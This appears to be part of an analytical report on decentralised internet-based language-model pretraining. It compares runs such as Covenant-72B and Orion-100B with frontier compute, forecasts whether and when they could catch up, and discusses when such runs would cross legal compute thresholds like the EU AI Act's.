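Some later projects sound larger because their developers measure size by parameters rather than compute. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz describes a June 2026 run by Macrocosmos, a company that builds on Bittensor, as the largest pretraining run over the open internet. The model has 100 billion parameters, but Macrocosmos stopped training after 1.1 billion tokens to save money. The run therefore used about 6.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly 1/700 of the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

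Orion-100B was a test of the system, and it went well. Macrocosmos split the model into 16 stages and ran three copies on 48 A100s, rented in five US data centres. The chips reached 31% utilisation during training, compared with about 24% for Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B. But at the reported speed of 9,000 tokens per second, training the model on 2 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter, would take seven years.

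Teutonic, which took over Covenant AI's old subnet, has not yet trained its promised trillion-parameter model. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) called the plan a wager that Bittensor's reward system mattered more than the people who built the subnet.

Teutonic's first model, finished in August, has 8.6 billion parameters. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the next one as a mixture-of-experts model with 110 billion parameters, about 7.3 billion of them active. The published version hasn't been pretrained yet, so its weights are random. Because so few of its parameters are active, the model would need 11 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's compute and about 270 trillion to reach the trend's figure for the end of 2026.

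Other developers have stopped trying to break records. Nous Research announced in *The Next Phase of Psyche* that its network will train several models in parallel after Consilience, because the company wants to move "from provability to performance". This may produce better models, but it divides the network's chips among several runs.

Records come in jumps, so one very large run could still put internet training back on the trend. But to reach 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of December in a run as long as Covenant-72B's, a project would already have to be training at 25 times that run's speed, and no known network is close to that speed.

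### What if the growth rates change?

Growth in frontier compute could also slow. Once training runs stop getting longer, yearly growth would fall by a factor of about 1.4, so a rate of 4.2x per year would become 3x.

The expansion of data centres also suggests growth closer to 3-fold a year than 5-fold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that OpenAI's data-centre capacity tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. OpenAI forecasts more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. If it reaches 12, capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year. If performance per watt also improves by a third each year, OpenAI's computing power will grow about 3.4-fold a year. Its largest training run could grow faster for a while, but only by using a bigger share of the company's chips.

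Companies or governments could also slow frontier runs deliberately. The last column below shows an extreme case, where the largest run stays at Grok 4's size. All the times assume a 1,000-fold gap, and the figures in brackets show the size at which the two runs would match.

| Internet runs grow | Frontier grows 5× a year | Frontier grows 3× a year | Frontier stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year | never | 13.5 years (1 × 10³³ FLOP) | 4.3 years (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
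| 10× a year | 10.0 years (5 × 10³³ FLOP) | 5.7 years (3 × 10²⁹ FLOP) | 3.0 years (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |
| 20× a year | 5.0 years (1.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP) | 3.6 years (3 × 10²⁸ FLOP) | 2.3 years (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) |

The gap may be more than 1,000-fold, because Grok 4 dates from July 2025. If unpublished frontier runs have kept growing about fivefold a year since then, the largest now uses roughly 7,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B did. Each of the times in the table would then be 28% longer.

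The supply of chips is a bigger problem. The Folding@home comparison suggests a ceiling of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for an internet run, and the Bitcoin comparison suggests about 3 × 10²⁷. In every scenario where the frontier keeps growing, internet runs would have to go far above both ceilings to match frontier runs. Even the earliest meeting point, at 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, is nine times the Bitcoin ceiling, and cheaper chips would raise that ceiling only about threefold by then.

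If internet training runs grew 20-fold a year from Covenant-72B in March 2026, they would also reach the ceilings quickly, passing the Folding@home figure in mid-2027 and the Bitcoin figure in early 2029. After that, they could grow only as fast as the pool of available chips.

Epoch AI thinks the growth could last longer. It estimates that internet runs could grow another 50- to 5,000-fold and concludes that the current rate could continue for 3 to 6 years. But at the runs' current growth rate of 20-fold a year, that would take only 1.3 to 2.8 years. The 3-to-6-year range fits growth of fourfold a year, which is the rate at which the gap with the frontier is closing. Epoch AI may have used the wrong rate, or it may have assumed that the ceilings on internet runs would rise along with the frontier.

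Internet training could therefore catch up within these ceilings only if frontier runs stopped growing or nearly stopped. If the largest companies paused voluntarily, internet projects could continue, but a legal limit on training compute would apply to those projects too.

Governments could supply more chips than volunteers do. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) considers training across sites as a way to combine Europe's small and fragmented stock of chips. Such a pool would consist of data centres, so it would be closer to a company's multi-site training than to Covenant-72B. Member states would also have to agree to it, a requirement the paper lists among the obstacles to building a large cluster in Europe.

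### Who expects it to happen?

Epoch AI doesn't expect internet runs to reach the frontier this decade. It argues that internet and frontier runs are growing at rates too similar for internet runs to catch up by then, and that the projects are unlikely to gather enough chips.

Jack Clark of Anthropic largely agrees. In January 2026, he answered "Probably not" to the question of whether an internet run could ever rival the frontier, but he expected such runs to become far larger (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 439*). Two months later, after Covenant-72B, he still thought internet training was a long way from the frontier. He could imagine people running models trained this way on their own devices, while cloud services mostly used proprietary models trained with far more compute. As a co-founder of a frontier company, he too has an interest in the matter.

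Some engineers doubt that training over the internet can reach frontier compute at all. Ege Erdil, whose work on data movement set out the latency wall, told Transformer for its article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* that training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers was almost impossible because the internet was too slow and unreliable. Cruz recalls an October 2025 debate where a leading researcher, whom he doesn't name, compared pretraining over the internet to "fighting gravity". Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B have since weakened the general objection to pretraining over the internet, though both were far below frontier scale.

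The most confident forecast that internet training will catch up comes from Brukhman, an investor, who wrote in July 2026 that the question was "no longer whether the gap will close, but when". He gave no date. His main evidence was Epoch AI's finding that internet runs were growing four times as fast as frontier runs, but Epoch AI concluded from the same figures that internet runs would not catch up this decade. By the time he wrote, the largest known internet run was already well below the trend.

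Gensyn's *Why the Future of Training Is Decentralized* bases its case on the size of future frontier runs. If the long-term trend holds, they will reach about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030 and need some 20 million H100-equivalents each, more than all the AI chips running at the end of 2025. This is a good argument that companies will have to spread their runs over several sites. It is also a reason to doubt that volunteers can keep up, because they would have to gather just as many chips.

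Developers' targets have been too optimistic so far. Kryś and colleagues reported in 2025 that startups in the field had raised about $145 million and aimed to train models as good as o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, by the end of that year. Covenant-72B, which came out after that deadline, was only comparable to LLaMA 2. The $145 million was also less than a third of the estimated cost of the Grok 4 run.

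Cruz is more cautious about dates. He hopes that networks will "one day" train the largest models in the world, but he doubts that methods like Covenant AI's can do this, partly because adding peers beyond a couple of dozen brings diminishing returns. He expects pipelines to do better. Macrocosmos still has to show that its own pipeline works with mixed hardware, participants it doesn't know, and machines that can drop out at short notice.

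### How many years behind?

The gap can also be expressed as a delay:

**delay in years = ln(gap) / ln(growth of frontier runs)**

If frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, a 1,000-fold lead over decentralised training amounts to 4.3 years of growth. If it grows threefold a year, the same lead amounts to 6.3 years, because the frontier would have taken longer to build it.

The historical record gives a somewhat longer delay for Covenant-72B. GPT-3 took an estimated 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. At fivefold growth a year, frontier runs would have passed Covenant-72B's 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP later that year, about five and a half years before it came out. Part of the difference is that Grok 4 was already eight months old in March 2026, and the rest is that the largest runs grew a little less than fivefold a year between GPT-3 and Grok 4.

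Covenant-72B was fewer years behind the frontier in ability than in compute, because Covenant AI could use methods and data that nobody had in 2020. It roughly matched LLaMA-2-70B, which was less than three years old at the time but wasn't at the frontier even in 2023.

Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms and data also reduce the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year. Researchers find optimisers that improve the model more with each token, model designs that need less arithmetic per token, and ways to select better text. A project that used the same chips for the same time every year could therefore produce a better model every year. At that rate, after two years its run would match one that used about nine times as much compute with the original methods.

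This makes it easier to match a fixed standard than to match the moving frontier. Suppose an internet project wants a model as good as Grok 4. If progress in algorithms continues at threefold a year, the time from Covenant-72B depends on how fast internet runs grow:

| Internet runs grow | Gain in effective compute per year | Time to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 3× | 6.3 years |
| 5× a year | 15× | 2.6 years |
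| 10× a year | 30× | 2.0 years |
| 20× a year | 60× | 1.7 years |

At fivefold growth, an internet run might match Grok 4 in late 2028 with about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly above the Folding@home ceiling and far below the Bitcoin one. By then Grok 4 would be more than three years old, and the companies would have used the same advances in their own larger runs.

The estimate assumes that internet projects learn new methods as soon as companies do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes three ways for a developer with little compute to become more efficient: invent better methods than its rivals, copy theirs, or use their models, for example to generate training text. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead. Copying takes time if companies keep their methods secret.

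Some evidence suggests that models trained over the internet perform about as well as others trained with similar compute. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index, which combines many benchmarks. That is similar to the score of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from the same period that took a similar amount of compute. This single comparison suggests that training over the internet didn't waste most of the compute, though it can't rule out a modest loss.

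Teutonic's first model may be an example of ability improving quickly without a record amount of training compute. According to dendriteholdings, it beat Covenant-72B on 10 of 11 tests with less than an eighth as many parameters. It scored 75.3 on MMLU, compared with Covenant-72B's 67.1. But nobody has independently reproduced these scores, and the developers have not disclosed the total compute, what data the participants used, or whether that data included test questions.

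### When would internet runs reach legal thresholds?

An internet run would reach the thresholds in AI laws long before it reached the frontier. Rahman (2026) describes several of these thresholds in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* The EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and requires their developers to evaluate them for safety and test them against attacks. California's SB 53 begins at 10²⁶ FLOP and requires developers to report incidents and be open about their safety practices. A US executive order, in effect from October 2023 to January 2025, set reporting thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP for most models and 10²³ FLOP for those trained mainly on biological sequences.

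Scher and colleagues proposed a much stricter rule in 2025. Their international agreement would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Covenant-72B, Consilience, INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B would all have fallen in the monitored range.

The dates in this table assume steady growth from Covenant-72B in March 2026.

| Threshold | Multiple of Covenant-72B | At 5× a year | At 10× a year | At 20× a year |
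|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (proposed ban) | 2.1 | August 2026 | July 2026 | June 2026 |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU AI Act) | 21 | early 2028 | mid-2027 | March 2027 |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (California SB 53) | 210 | mid-2029 | mid-2028 | late 2027 |

All three dates in the first row have passed, and no known training run over the internet has reached 10²⁴ FLOP. The later dates are therefore more likely to be too early than too late.

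A well-funded project could still reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. At Covenant-72B's efficiency, including the work its validator discarded, a run of that size would need nearly 10,000 H100-equivalents for three months, or chip time worth about $40 million. It would still be far from the frontier, since Grok 4's run was 50 times as large.

Crossing the threshold would raise the question of who must obey the rules. Every large internet run so far has had an organiser, such as Covenant AI or Prime Intellect, that chose and published the model. Kryś and colleagues warn that a network with no central coordinator would have no obvious party to hold responsible and would be hard to shut down. They also say that no training project is fully decentralised yet.

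The level of ability that corresponds to a fixed compute threshold also changes over time. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a run of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two years could match one of 10²⁵ FLOP today. An internet project could then stay well below the EU's threshold while training a model as capable as one that would need enough compute to exceed it today. A small company with its own data centre could do the same.

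Governance researchers disagree about how urgent this is. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that fears about training across many sites were overstated, because only around a dozen companies own enough computing power for a frontier model, wherever they put it. With so few owners, governments can track them through their chip purchases and cloud companies' records. Rahman is more worried that scattered hardware could weaken rules based on compute, and recommends that governments register clusters by memory as well as speed.

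Kryś and colleagues take a position between these views. They expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because those companies can adopt any method that works for volunteers and run it on far more chips. But they also think capable models will spread to more people. Whether governments need to intervene depends partly on how far decentralised projects lag behind the frontier. If those projects stay far enough behind for society to develop defences, intervention may be unnecessary.

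Epoch AI concludes more narrowly that if regulators can enforce their rules only in large data centres, the biggest model an internet project can train sets a limit on what those rules can control. That limit is now around 5 × 10²³ FLOP for pretraining, but reinforcement learning could raise it. Erdil told Transformer that this type of training was still poorly understood, so any forecast about it was highly uncertain.
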